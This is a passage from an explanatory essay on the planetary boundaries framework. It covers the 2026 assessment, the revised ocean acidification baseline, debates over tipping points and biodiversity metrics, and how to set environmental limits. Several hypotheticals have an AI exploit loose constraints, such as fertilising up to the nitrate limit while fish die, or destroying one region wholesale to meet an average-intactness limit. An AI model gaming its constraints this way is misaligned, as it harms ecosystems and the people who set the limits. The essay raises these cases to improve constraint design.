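| Freshwater change: rivers | Land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Freshwater change: soil | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| Biogeochemical flows: nitrogen | Nitrogen fixed for agriculture (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 165 |
| Biogeochemical flows: phosphorus | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
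| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | at least 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none | exceeded | exceeded |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze (optical depth) between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | at least 277 | 263 | 285.7 | 286 |

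According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, an article in an Indian environmental magazine, the 2026 assessment places climate change, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and novel entities in the high-risk zone. Land, fresh water and ocean acidification are between the limit and the high-risk line. Only ozone and aerosols are within their limits, though aerosol haze over South Asia exceeds the regional limit. PIK and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), the official companion to the assessment, has 14 readings rather than 13, apparently because it includes that regional figure.

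PIK reports that all seven exceeded boundaries are getting worse, and We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* adds that all seven are further beyond their limits than ever recorded. The carbon dioxide figures fit this trend well. If the concentration rises by 3 ppm a year, it would reach the high-risk line in about eight years.

Two other rows seem to contradict it, with forest cover rising from 59 to 64 per cent and the human share of plant growth falling from 30 to 21 per cent. Neither change can be a real recovery. Five per cent of the world's original forest is an area roughly the size of India, and nobody has grown that much forest in a year. A change in data or method is a far more likely cause, so the two figures in each row shouldn't be subtracted from one another.

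The nitrogen, phosphorus and freshwater values haven't changed. The freshwater values in the 2025 edition describe average conditions from 2010 to 2019. PIK's judgement that these processes are worsening must therefore rest on longer trends, and the yearly assessment doesn't include new measurements of every process. A gauge in a wetland can show an AI within hours that it has taken too much water, but an AI relying only on the global freshwater figure could drain rivers for years before the figure changed.

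PIK also summarizes the state of the planet with a single symbol, which marks the median of all the control variables. In 2025 it lay near the top of the zone of increasing risk. The symbol is easy to read, but the median would make a bad constraint because six of the 13 control variables could be at disastrous levels while it stayed safe. The safe operating space is a stricter test because it requires every control variable to stay within its limit.

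### Did the ocean change, or the baseline?

The limit for ocean acidification depends on a reference value. When seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it becomes more acidic and its aragonite saturation falls. Below a saturation of 1, bare aragonite tends to dissolve. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at 80 per cent of the pre-industrial average for surface water. They took that average to be 3.44, which made the limit 2.75.

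Scientists had expected the ocean acidification boundary to be crossed for some time. In 2024, when PIK still judged the ocean to be just inside the limit, Levke Caesar said it would be "really, really difficult" to prevent this, as quoted in OA-ICC's *Inaugural Planetary Health Check finds ocean acidification on the brink* (2024). The 2025 Planetary Health Check reported the crossing and also used a new pre-industrial average for aragonite saturation of 3.57, which raised the limit to 2.86. The ocean was at 2.84, just below the new limit.

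A saturation of 2.84 would have been safe under the old limit of 2.75. It is 17 per cent below the old baseline and 20 per cent below the new one. Global saturation has been falling by about 0.1 a decade, so it would have taken roughly nine more years to reach the old limit. The boundary was therefore crossed in 2025 entirely because the baseline was revised. The estimate for the present-day ocean had moved away from the limit, up from the figure of about 2.8 given by Richardson and colleagues.

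An AI ordered to keep the ocean within this planetary boundary would have met its constraint the day before the 2025 edition came out and broken it the day after, even though the ocean had not changed.

There is a reasonable case for the new baseline. Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, found that the old figure of 3.44 had been given without a reference. They recalculated it from ice-core measurements of carbon dioxide, and got 3.44 using the air of about 1850 (289 ppm) and 3.57 using the air of about 1750 (276 ppm). The earlier date comes before most industrial pollution, but carbon dioxide also varied naturally by several parts per million over the last thousand years, so no single pre-industrial value is right. Findlay and colleagues used 3.57 as a precaution wherever they needed one number.

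Their central estimates were less dramatic than PIK's announcement. They put the limit at 2.80 and the ocean in 2020 at 2.90, each with an uncertainty of about 0.05. On those figures, the ocean had entered the band of uncertainty around the limit but had not crossed the limit itself.

Findlay and colleagues also found that the limit was too weak for its purpose. Rockström and colleagues had chosen 80 per cent to keep polar surface water from falling below a saturation of 1 and most warm-water coral reefs above 3.5, the level at which conditions become marginal for their growth. About a fifth of the Arctic's surface water is now below 1, up from a twentieth in pre-industrial times. The average in all three tropical ocean regions has dropped below 3.5. To protect the corals, the global average would have to stay at about 85 per cent of its pre-industrial value. Findlay and colleagues suggest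 a limit of 90 per cent, which the whole surface ocean had passed by 2000.

The same slow decline therefore crosses the limit around 2000, in the early 2020s or in the 2030s, depending on the version of the limit. Findlay and Feely call the single value "somewhat arbitrary", which seems fair. The damage to shells and reefs doesn't depend on where the limit is set or whether its baseline is 3.44.

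The 2026 value is 2.85, slightly better than the year before, but the improvement is probably another artefact, because the underlying data changed. A European Space Agency (ESA) note, *OC4C data in the Planetary Health Check 2025 report*, names one dataset as the basis of the 2025 assessment. For 2026, researchers supplied an improved version of that dataset and several others, according to ESA's *Poster ocean acidification in the planetary boundaries framework*. The value is about 0.01 beyond the limit, much less than the uncertainty in either number. In *Ocean Acidification in the Planetary Boundaries Framework*, Mathesius and Caesar (2026) are already reconsidering how PIK should assess this boundary, including whether to look below the surface and whether to use a different indicator.

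### How the boundaries interact

Rockström and colleagues set each limit by assuming that people had not crossed any of the others, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. The safe value of each variable depends on the others, so the safe operating space shrinks as people cross more limits, which the table does not show.

Forest loss can make carbon dioxide build up faster in the air even if emissions stay the same. Over the past 150 years, land and ocean together have absorbed more than half of humanity's greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose emissions would add 6 ppm of carbon dioxide to the air each year, but land and ocean absorb half, leaving a rise of 3 ppm. If forest loss, heat and drought reduced the share absorbed to 40 per cent, the same emissions would add 3.6 ppm a year, and the concentration would go from 426 to 450 ppm in under seven years instead of eight. The 2026 assessment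 pays special attention to this risk, including the possibility that current models overestimate how much carbon the land will go on absorbing.

Richardson and colleagues tested different combinations of carbon dioxide levels and forest loss in a computer model of the Earth. They concluded that scientists can't judge the two separately.

Improving one boundary can worsen another. Sulphate particles from burning coal and oil cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, so when governments clean up the air, the aerosol reading improves but radiative forcing rises. An AI under limits on both would have to cut greenhouse gases faster to make up for the lost cooling.

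Steffen and colleagues named climate change and biosphere integrity as the two core boundaries. Both operate across the whole Earth and are connected to all the other processes. The climate and living things have shaped each other for nearly four billion years, and geologists often divide Earth's history by large changes in one or both. Steffen and colleagues argued that a big enough change in either could push the Earth out of its Holocene state by itself. Crossing one of the other boundaries could seriously harm people and make it harder to stay within a core boundary, but it would not by itself move the Earth into a new state.

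The lists of causes in the 2025 edition give some support to this. Six of the other eight processes appear among the causes of damage to biosphere integrity: land-system change, climate change, freshwater change, biogeochemical flows, novel entities and ocean acidification. No other process has so many. Climate change helps to drive damage to living nature, forests and fresh water. But land-system change also appears as a cause of three others, so counting connections isn't enough to separate the core boundaries from the rest. The better argument is about how the harm spreads. If people felled every forest on Earth, most of the global damage would come through a changed climate and the loss of living things.

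For the same reason, the core boundaries are hard to give an AI as separate rules. A farm AI could spread nitrogen, drain a river and clear a wood, and all three would eventually reduce biosphere integrity. Someone would have to decide how much of the damage to attribute to each.

### What it means to cross a planetary boundary

PIK compares its assessment to a blood test. A crossed planetary boundary is a warning like high cholesterol, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't show when or whether one will happen.

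Sakschewski and colleagues write that damage becomes more likely the further a variable goes past its limit, but that nobody can yet describe this increase precisely. The limits don't come with probabilities. An engineer who writes a threshold constraint must choose δ, the chance of a breach that people will accept, but she can't use the framework to estimate how much harm a breach would cause. She can conclude only that 420 ppm of carbon dioxide is worse than 360, and that 450 is probably very bad.

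She also can't assume that equal overshoots are equally dangerous. Nitrogen use is 2.7 times its limit and carbon dioxide is only 1.2 times its limit, but these ratios depend on where each scale begins. Measured from the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm rather than from zero, carbon dioxide has risen by 146 ppm, about twice the 70 ppm rise that the limit allows.

Staying within all nine boundaries also doesn't guarantee that a particular ecosystem will be safe. Nitrate from one farm could still kill a wetland even if the world used only 60 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Sakschewski and colleagues present the framework as an addition to local tools, such as chemical safety standards and the protection of particular species.

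The 2023 paper by Richardson and colleagues is still the latest peer-reviewed update of all nine boundaries, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Ocean acidification*. The yearly assessments have reviewers too. The 18 reviewers in 2025 included Findlay and several other outside experts, but five were also among the report's authors. The 2023 limits are therefore the safer starting point for a constraint that might bind an AI for decades, with later revisions judged one at a time.

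Crossing a boundary doesn't have to be permanent. Carbon dioxide would fall slowly if emissions stopped, and people could replant forests. Globaïa cites the ozone layer as proof that recovery is possible. Ozone is a slightly imperfect example, because the global average has been within its limit in every assessment from 2009 onward, but a ban on the chemicals responsible did stop the decline and start a slow recovery. Globaïa goes too far in adding that none of the breaches are permanent yet. Even if the extinction rate returned to 10 per million species a year, the species that had already died out would still be gone.

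## Is there a tipping point behind each limit?

Extinction is permanent, but people can undo much other damage to nature. How easily depends on how an ecosystem responds as the pressure on it rises and falls. *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (Brook, Ellis and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of response. In a smooth response, damage grows in proportion to the pressure. In a steep one, feedbacks amplify the damage once the pressure reaches a certain level. A folded response also has a sudden jump, but the ecosystem follows a different path as it recovers than it did as it declined. At some levels of pressure it can therefore settle into either of two states, depending on its history. Ecologists call this hysteresis. A tipping point is the level of pressure at which rapid change begins in a steep or folded response.

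### One lake, three curves

A simple model of a lake can produce all three responses. Stephen Carpenter, Donald Ludwig and William Brock published a model of this type in 1999. Let P be the phosphorus in the water, F the inflow of phosphorus from farms, and r the strength with which mud on the lake bed releases old phosphorus when the water turns murky. In simplified units,

dP/dt = F − P + r × P⁸ / (1 + P⁸).

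The lake's phosphorus level settles where the right-hand side is zero. If r is 0, P equals F, so phosphorus rises in proportion to the inflow.

If r is 0.4, the line bends, and at its steepest point each extra unit of inflow adds more than five units of phosphorus to the water. But when the farms cut back, the lake recovers along the same curve.

If r is 1, the curve folds. The lake stays fairly clear until the inflow reaches 0.66, then its phosphorus roughly doubles and it turns murky. Cutting the inflow back to 0.6 doesn't clear it, because the mud now keeps the water rich in phosphorus. To clear the lake, the farms have to cut the inflow below 0.39, about 40 per cent less than the level that tipped it. Between 0.39 and 0.66, the lake can be in either state. At an inflow of 0.5, for instance, P settles at either 0.50 or 1.45.

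Suppose an engineer limits the inflow to 0.5. On the straight line, 0.5 isn't special, because going from 0.45 to 0.5 does as much harm as going from 0.5 to 0.55. On the steep curve, the limit keeps the lake away from the worst part, and mistakes can be repaired. On the folded curve, it keeps a clear lake clear but also lets a murky lake stay murky forever. An AI that held the inflow at exactly 0.5 would satisfy the limit in either lake. The clear lake could still turn murky without the AI breaking the limit on steady inflow, if a single storm washed in enough phosphorus to push P above 1. The engineer therefore also needs a gauge in the lake to measure P.

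### Which boundaries have a tipping point?

In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), Rockström, Richardson and Steffen say that some of the framework's nine processes have global tipping points, such as climate change through melting ice. They assume that most of the others, including biosphere integrity, do not. The table combines their statement with the longer of the two 2009 papers that introduced the framework.

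| Process | Global tipping point? | Where change has been abrupt, or might be |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Ice sheets |
| Ocean acidification | Yes | Coral reefs |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | The ozone hole over Antarctica |
| Biogeochemical flows | Possibly, for phosphorus | Oxygen loss in the sea; murky lakes |
| Land-system change | None known | Rainforest turning into savanna |
| Freshwater change | None known | Regional rainfall |
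| Aerosol loading | None known | The Asian monsoon |
| Biosphere integrity | Assumed not | Populations in shrinking patches of habitat |
| Novel entities | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the processes in the top three rows differ from one another. The ozone hole opened quickly once stratospheric chlorine reached a certain level, and it is slowly closing as the chlorine declines, so its curve seems steep rather than folded. Ice sheets are more likely to have a folded curve. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so a little cooling would not rebuild it.

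Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist made a similar list in a 2012 report for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California. They found no global tipping point for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols or chemical pollution, and concluded that global limits on these six are arbitrary. The Stockholm Resilience Centre calls the report "error-filled" and objects that a planetary boundary was never meant to be a tipping point.

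The two sides agree on most of the table, but they disagree about whether a limit with no tipping point behind it is arbitrary. Nordhaus and his co-authors go too far in saying that it is. A town has good reasons to set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, because crashes become deadlier as cars go faster, even though nothing abrupt happens at 51. But physics doesn't determine whether the limit should be 50 or 48.

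The American biogeochemist William Schlesinger raised a different objection in a 2009 commentary. He worried that governments would wait to act until they were close to a limit, and that slow, scattered damage could continue almost indefinitely in the meantime. His objection applies to every row of the table, since a lake on the straight line deteriorates all the way up to the limit.

### Could all the land tip at once?

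Brook and colleagues named three conditions that make life on all the continents more likely to pass a tipping point together: the pressure is similar everywhere, ecosystems respond to it in similar ways, and a collapse in one place spreads quickly to others.

A made-up example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the land consists of 100 regions, each of which collapses at its own level of warming, the first at 1.04 °C, the next at 1.08 °C, and so on up to 5 °C. Each region collapses abruptly, yet the global share of intact regions declines in a straight line, by 1 percentage point for each 0.04 °C. Now suppose that each collapse also weakens the surviving regions, lowering the limit of each by 0.02 °C. The global decline becomes twice as steep but is still a straight line. If each collapse lowers the other limits by 0.05 °C instead, the first collapse sets off the second, the second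 sets off the third, and all 100 regions collapse at 1.04 °C.

Brook and colleagues think the real continents are much more like the weakly connected version, because oceans and mountain ranges keep most species from spreading, and changing vegetation releases carbon dioxide slowly and in small amounts compared with what people emit. They did find one exception, in which intensive farming in the western United States fed migrating snow geese so well that their numbers soared, and the geese then wrecked marshes in the Arctic.

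Brook and colleagues checked four pressures and found the conditions for a global tipping point missing for each. Climate change will shift rainfall differently from place to place. Clearing land has such mixed effects that the world's total plant growth stayed fairly steady for half a century while farming expanded. Breaking habitat into small patches can make a population crash, typically when 10 to 30 per cent of the original habitat is left, but the level depends on the species and what lies between the patches. The number of species on Earth is falling, yet on roughly two-thirds of the land, newly arrived species outnumber those that have disappeared locally. Brook and colleagues conclude that ecology provides no minimum number of species for a healthy planet, but not that extinctions are harmless.

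In their reply, *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, published in the same journal issue, Lenton and Williams (2013) agree with much of this. They hold that global tipping points have been rare and came from the Earth system as a whole, connected through the air and the ocean, rather than from weakly linked local ecosystems. One example is the likely freezing of the whole Earth some 700 million years ago. Ice reflected sunlight, which cooled the planet and formed more ice, and melting the ice took far more carbon dioxide than would have kept it from forming. No forest or marsh could have started this by itself.

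That leaves a gap in Brook and colleagues' argument, because people are now changing the air and the ocean. They acknowledge that carbon dioxide has linked ecosystems across the world over geological time, and describe one event that may meet their own conditions. About 200 million years ago, coral reefs seem to have disappeared everywhere at once, probably because a huge release of carbon dioxide made the sea warmer and more acidic.

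### The quarrel over extinction

The fiercest dispute has been about biosphere integrity. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, attack the limit of 10 extinctions a year for every million species. They point out that an extinction rate depends on the period it covers, because the rate jumps when the last member of a species dies. If there are eight million species on Earth, a single extinction in one day gives a rate for that day of about 46 per million species per year, more than four times the limit, and the rate drops to zero the next day if no other species dies out.

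Averaging the extinction rate over a decade removes the jumps, but it doesn't solve the deeper problem of how local extinctions could make ecosystems collapse worldwide. When Polynesians settled Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that the global rate for the decade would have been exceptional. Montoya and colleagues ask why the loss of birds that lived only on Hawaii should make ecosystems collapse on distant continents. No one has given a good answer, and it is hard to imagine one.

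Montoya and colleagues also think the framework does practical harm. People who believe nature can absorb any pressure within the limits may keep depleting it as long as nothing collapses. Some foresters in Europe wanted to prevent a tipping point in timber supply by thinning woods and planting hardier trees, which endangered old-growth forest and the species that depend on it. Montoya and colleagues would rather measure how much particular ecosystems change under pressure, how fast they recover, how widely they fluctuate and how long they last.

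Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied on the Stockholm Resilience Centre's website when the article appeared online in late 2017. They quoted their 2015 paper, which states that a planetary boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They wrote that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and had included biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate, water and nutrients. They also answered the charge of complacency effectively. Montoya and colleagues had praised an international target to protect 17 per cent of the world's land, but if people would relax on reaching a planetary boundary, they would presumably relax on reaching that target too, and they would reach it much sooner.

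*Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, by Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, was the last paper in the journal's exchange. It quotes their opponents, who had compared the tipping point to a cliff and the planetary boundary to a fence near it, and calls the image entertaining but not useful. The image also undermines the main defence of the framework, because people put a fence near a cliff because the cliff is there, and the framework's authors assume that biosphere integrity has no tipping point.

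Public descriptions of the framework have been no clearer. Future Earth's *A planetary boundary for biodiversity*, a sympathetic account from 2015, likened the boundaries to avalanche warning signs and said they show that "we are approaching a potential threshold". The 2025 report by Sakschewski and colleagues defines planetary boundaries as "thresholds" in its list of key terms, although the same entry explains them in terms of rising risk. Montoya and colleagues misread the 2015 paper, partly because the framework had been described unclearly.

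Their rejoinder also says, wrongly, that land-use change is nowhere near its limit in any version of the framework. The 2015 version had already placed it beyond the limit. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018), in *A doubly frustrating exchange*, responded to a further complaint, that the framework leaves its terms undefined, by pointing to a table in the 2015 paper that gives each control variable and its limit. They are right that the extinction rate has a unit and a limit. But the rate is a stand-in for genetic diversity, which nobody can yet measure worldwide, and defining the rate clearly doesn't show that it tracks genetic diversity.

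Eight years later, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) reasoned in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* that if humanity had crossed a tipping point for biodiversity, wildlife should be crashing in Africa south of the Sahara, where the human population has grown three and a half times in 50 years. They took 1,623 series of African animal counts from the Living Planet Index, the conservation group WWF's measure, which shows an average decline of 73 per cent in the populations it tracks worldwide. About two-thirds of the series contained only two, three or four counts, and these fluctuated widely, probably because animals are hard to count. Series with seven or more counts showed stable or growing populations on average. Of the 14 mammals with the best records, only the black rhino was mostly declining, because of poaching.

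This is good evidence that Africa's monitored wildlife isn't collapsing, but it doesn't refute the framework. The limit implies rising risk, not a certain crash by 2026. Surveyors also count animals mainly where some remain, so the average for surviving herds omits losses in places such as a savanna that became a maize field in 1985. Pimm and colleagues note that many of these species occupy only a fraction of their former range.

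### A search through 4,601 results

Ecologists can test whether tipping points are common in ordinary ecosystems. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) made the largest attempt so far in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*. They gathered published meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of species. They left out laboratory work, and their 36 datasets contain 4,601 results from field experiments and observations.

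Each result compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one:

response = ln(disturbed / undisturbed).

If a fertilised plot grows 300 grams of plants and an unfertilised plot beside it grows 200, the response is ln(300/200), or about 0.41. Hillebrand and colleagues looked at how the responses changed as the pressure increased, and ran three tests on each dataset.

They first tested whether stronger pressure changed the responses at all, and it did in 23 of the 36 datasets. They then tested whether the spread of the responses changed as pressure increased, since some ecosystems should tip before others and produce a wide mixture of results. The spread changed in eight datasets, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only at the most extreme pressure. Only the remaining three were consistent with a tipping point: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals, and of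 fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. Finally, they looked for two separate clusters of responses, as expected if ecosystems had two stable states, and found them in none of the datasets.

When Hillebrand and colleagues pooled all the results, they also found that some ecosystem measures had changed more than fivefold under even the weakest disturbances. Hillebrand warned, in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), that anyone who waits for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, until people forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like. The data support this worry, which Schlesinger had raised eleven years earlier.

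### Could the tests have found a tipping point?

Hillebrand and colleagues found that in many cases their tests could not detect tipping points. They simulated datasets with known tipping points, added random noise and ran the tests again. The tests worked on perfect data, but with moderate noise the test for two clusters failed completely. The test for spread also weakened rapidly, unless every ecosystem in the dataset tipped at the same pressure.

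As a rough calculation, suppose half the ecosystems in a dataset have tipped and half have not, and that the responses in each half form a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The combined curve has two humps only if the averages of the halves are more than 2σ apart. The fivefold changes under weak pressure suggest that σ is at least 0.8 in the pooled data. The averages would then have to differ by 1.6, so a second hump would appear only if tipping changed an ecosystem by a factor of about five. If tipping halved the plants in a lake, the effect would be too small to produce one. The spread within a single dataset may be smaller, so the separate tests were probably somewhat more sensitive.

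The experiments were also short and local. Few lasted more than some tens of generations of the organisms in them, and a small plot can recover with seeds and insects from the intact land around it, while a whole ruined valley can't. None of the three tests looks directly for hysteresis, which would require raising the pressure, lowering it again and seeing whether the ecosystem comes back the same way. Researchers who have followed individual lakes, coasts and savannas over time have found many abrupt shifts.

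The study is fairly good evidence that ecosystems don't share a tipping point, because the test for spread could still detect a shared one despite the noise. It isn't evidence that they have no tipping points at all. This matters to an engineer who hopes to set one limit for every lake. Hillebrand and colleagues also conclude that safe operating spaces probably can't be quantified, but that would follow only if a safe limit had to come before a tipping point. People can also set a limit by deciding how much damage they will accept, and the 4,601 measurements of pressure and damage are very useful for that.

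### Coral reefs and the Amazon

Tropical coral reefs are the strongest case for a tipping point that people are now crossing. They nearly meet the conditions that Brook and colleagues set, because the whole tropical ocean is warming and most corals bleach when the water stays about 1 °C above its usual summer maximum. The second *Global Tipping Points Report*, published in October 2025 by an international team led by Timothy Lenton, gave a central estimate of 1.2 °C of global warming for the tipping point of warm-water reefs, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The world had already warmed by about 1.4 °C, and heat strong enough to cause bleaching had reached more than four-fifths of the world's reefs since 2023.

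Not all reef scientists accept this. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland agreed that reefs are declining, but said there are signs that corals can adapt and that some reefs could survive 2 °C of warming. If he is right, the world's reefs will disappear over a wide range of temperatures, like the 100 regions that collapse separately. The curve for a single reef may still be folded, because seaweed often overgrows dead coral and keeps young coral from settling, so cooler water alone may not bring the reef back.

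The reef estimate can also be used to check the carbon dioxide limit. By the rough formula given earlier, with 3 °C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, 1.2 °C corresponds to about 369 parts per million. That is above the planetary boundary of 350 and well below the high-risk line of 450. In this case there does seem to be a tipping point, and the boundary is on the safe side of it. Carbon dioxide in the air passed 369 parts per million around 2000.

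In Mongabay's interview *Ocean acidification threatens planetary health* (2025), Rockström described the loss of reefs as a fast effect of ocean acidification. Among the slower and more catastrophic effects, he named a shutdown of the Atlantic current that carries heat north, which he said several recent studies could not rule out. But the danger to this current comes mainly from warming and fresh meltwater, not acidity. A limit on aragonite saturation would do little to protect it, so an engineer trying to prevent a shutdown would have to rely on the climate limits.

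The Amazon is a less certain case. In 2013, Brook and colleagues cited models in which the rainforest dries into savanna within decades once the world warms by more than 3 or 4 °C. The 2025 *Global Tipping Points Report* found that the danger begins at much lower warming, about 1.5 °C, if deforestation continues. Warming and deforestation reinforce each other because the forest recycles its own rain. Trees in the east return water to the air, and the wind carries it west, where it falls on trees further inland. Felling one part of the forest therefore weakens the next, which makes the Amazon much more closely connected than the world's land as a whole.

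The evidence for any particular number is weak. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote in 2021, with only low confidence, that warming and deforestation together make the Amazon more likely to tip into a dry state this century. Sakschewski and colleagues report early warning signs of tipping in some major systems. Those signs are worrying, but they don't show how much more forest people could safely clear. An engineer can't wait for a precise answer, because the most convincing evidence would come from the collapse itself.

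### Setting a limit without a cliff

When there is no cliff, people have to choose the limit by choosing an amount of damage. Let D(x) be the damage at pressure x, and let D* be the most damage that they will accept. The limit L is then the pressure at which

D(L) = D*.

Ecologists can estimate D, but D* is a matter of policy. Suppose the wetland downstream of the AI's farm loses 5 per cent of its fish for each milligram of nitrate nitrogen per litre. For this same wetland, the limit is 2 milligrams per litre if the public will accept losing 10 per cent of the fish, and 1 milligram if it will accept losing only 5 per cent.

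Fish also die when the reading is below the limit. A threshold constraint doesn't count these deaths, since it treats every reading under 2 as equally good. If the gauge reads 0.8 and more fertiliser would grow a little more wheat, the AI has no reason to stop before the reading comes as close to 2 as its forecasts allow. It could kill another 6 per cent of the fish without breaking any rule. Schlesinger could only suspect that governments would use up the whole allowance. A capable AI that is trying to maximise the harvest will do so whenever that increases the harvest, because the rule doesn't penalise damage below the limit.

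The engineer can correct this by charging for the damage as well as limiting it. Let W be the value of the harvest and λ the amount of harvest that people would give up to avoid one unit of damage. The AI then chooses a plan that makes

W − λ × D(x)

as large as possible, while still keeping x below L with probability 1 − δ. On a straight line, the charge does most of the work and the limit is a backstop in case someone has set λ too low. The charge is only as good as the estimate of D, though, and Hillebrand and colleagues found that responses vary widely even under light pressure.

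The shape of the curve matters more for δ, the accepted risk of a breach. A one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the limit might be tolerable if the lake would recover within a year, but one in a thousand may be too high if the lake has a folded curve. The engineer often won't know which kind of lake she has. If she wrongly assumes that it could tip for good, the farm loses some wheat each year until she learns better. If she wrongly assumes that it couldn't, the village may have a murky lake until the farms cut their phosphorus by 40 per cent.

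## What does a global figure hide about particular ecosystems?

Suppose a continent has ten regions of equal size, and its government orders an AI to keep the average intactness of their ecosystems at 90 per cent or higher. Nine regions are untouched and score 100. The AI has drained, cleared and paved the tenth, which scores 0. The average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90,

so the AI has met the limit even though one region has lost everything. If it had done slight damage everywhere instead, leaving every region at 89, it would have broken the limit.

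A limit of L on the average of n equal regions allows the complete loss of n × (1 − L) of them, provided the others stay intact. A global limit of 90 per cent would therefore allow the complete loss of a tenth of the world's ice-free land, or about 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Europe.

A global average hides little about carbon dioxide, because the gas mixes through the air so thoroughly that a reading in Hawaii is a good guide to the concentration over Peru. Frogs, river water and haze are spread less evenly, so a global average can hide local differences in them.

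### Counting extinctions

The framework's first measure of living nature was the extinction rate, with a limit of 10 extinctions a year for every million species. If Earth has eight million species, that limit allows 80 extinctions a year, regardless of which species are lost.

The extinction rate also doesn't measure what happens to a species before its last member dies. Suppose a frog species lives in 41 wetlands, including the one downstream of the AI's farm. If pollution and drainage wipe it out in 40 of them, the extinction rate stays the same.

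In *Approaches to defining a planetary boundary for biodiversity*, Mace and colleagues (2014) judged the case for this measure weak. They thought no better of species richness, the number of species in a place, and found that neither measure scales well from local to global level. Richness can fall across two islands without falling on either. If each island has 100 native plant species that the other lacks, the two have 200 together. If ships then bring the same 50 weed species to both islands, and the weeds replace 50 native species on each, each island still has 100 species, but together they have only 150.

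Mace and colleagues suggested basing the boundary on three other aspects of biodiversity. One is the "genetic library of life", the inherited information that living things carry. A biologist could estimate it by adding up the lengths of the branches of the evolutionary tree, so that a species with no close relatives counts for more. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, last shared an ancestor with any other living species about 250 million years ago. Its extinction would remove far more of the tree than the extinction of a mouse species with many close relatives, but both losses count equally in the extinction rate. The other two aspects are the variety of roles that species play, such as pollinating or grazing, and the condition and extent of each biome, a major type of ecosystem such as tundra or tropical grassland.

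They also proposed that biodiversity may matter to the safe operating space mainly through its effects on the other boundaries. That is a good reason to protect forests, but a much weaker reason to protect a rare frog that has no noticeable effect on the climate.

In 2015, Steffen and colleagues divided the boundary along similar lines, into genetic diversity and functional diversity. Genetic diversity allows life as a whole to adapt when conditions change, as Krieger explains for the climate initiative of Germany's Helmholtz research centres, while functional diversity keeps ecosystems doing the work that people and the Earth system depend on. Steffen and colleagues kept the extinction rate for genetic diversity and used a measure of local abundance for functional diversity.

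### The Biodiversity Intactness Index

The Biodiversity Intactness Index is the average abundance of the species that originally lived in a place, as a percentage of their abundance in undisturbed habitat. Unlike the extinction rate, it changes when a population shrinks, so a marsh's score falls if it loses half its frogs.

Steffen and colleagues wanted to know whether ecosystems still contained the full range of traits they need to function, but nobody had the trait data, so they used the index as a substitute. They set the limit at 90 per cent and acknowledged that the safe value could be anywhere from 90 down to 30 per cent.

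The index averages over species, so it can hide losses within a single marsh, just as it can across the ten regions. A marsh scores 90 if it has lost one of its ten original species and kept the other nine at their original numbers, but also if all ten have declined by a tenth.

The index also does not count species that arrive after people disturb a place. Some of them may pollinate plants or hold soil as well as the native species did, and others may do damage.

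Newbold, Hudson and colleagues (2016), in *Has land use pushed terrestrial biodiversity beyond the planetary boundary*, made the first worldwide map of the index. Until then, researchers had estimated it only for seven countries in southern Africa, from expert opinion. The team used about 2.4 million records of 39,123 species at 18,659 sites to estimate how wildlife responds to four pressures: land-use type, land-use intensity, human population density, and distance to the nearest road. They then used global maps of these pressures for about 2005 to calculate the expected intactness of each square kilometre of land.

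They ran the calculation once for original species only and once with newly arrived species counted equally. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Result | Original species only | Newcomers included |
|---|---|---|
| Average abundance remaining worldwide | 84.6% (82.2–91.6%) | 88.0% (83.5–94.8%) |
| Share of land below the 90% limit | 58.1% (40.4–70.2%) | 48.4% (30.9–66.5%) |
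| Biomes below the limit, out of 14 | 9 (4–12) | 7 (1–12) |
| Biodiversity hotspots below the limit, out of 34 | 22 (7–31) | 12 (5–32) |

The journal's summary of the paper puts the share of land at 65 per cent, but the paper itself gives 58.1.

The first two rows show how much an average can hide. The confidence interval for the world average runs up to 91.6 per cent, so the world as a whole might have been within the limit. Yet even at the low end of the confidence interval for the share of land below the limit, that share is two-fifths. If the average gives every square kilometre equal weight, the land below the limit must have averaged between 73 and 81 per cent, because the rest averaged at least 90 and presumably no more than 100.

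The damage was greatest in grasslands and least in tundra and northern forests. Low scores are expected in the hotspots, because these areas have already lost most of their natural vegetation. But they are also rich in species that live nowhere else, so local losses there are the most likely to become extinctions.

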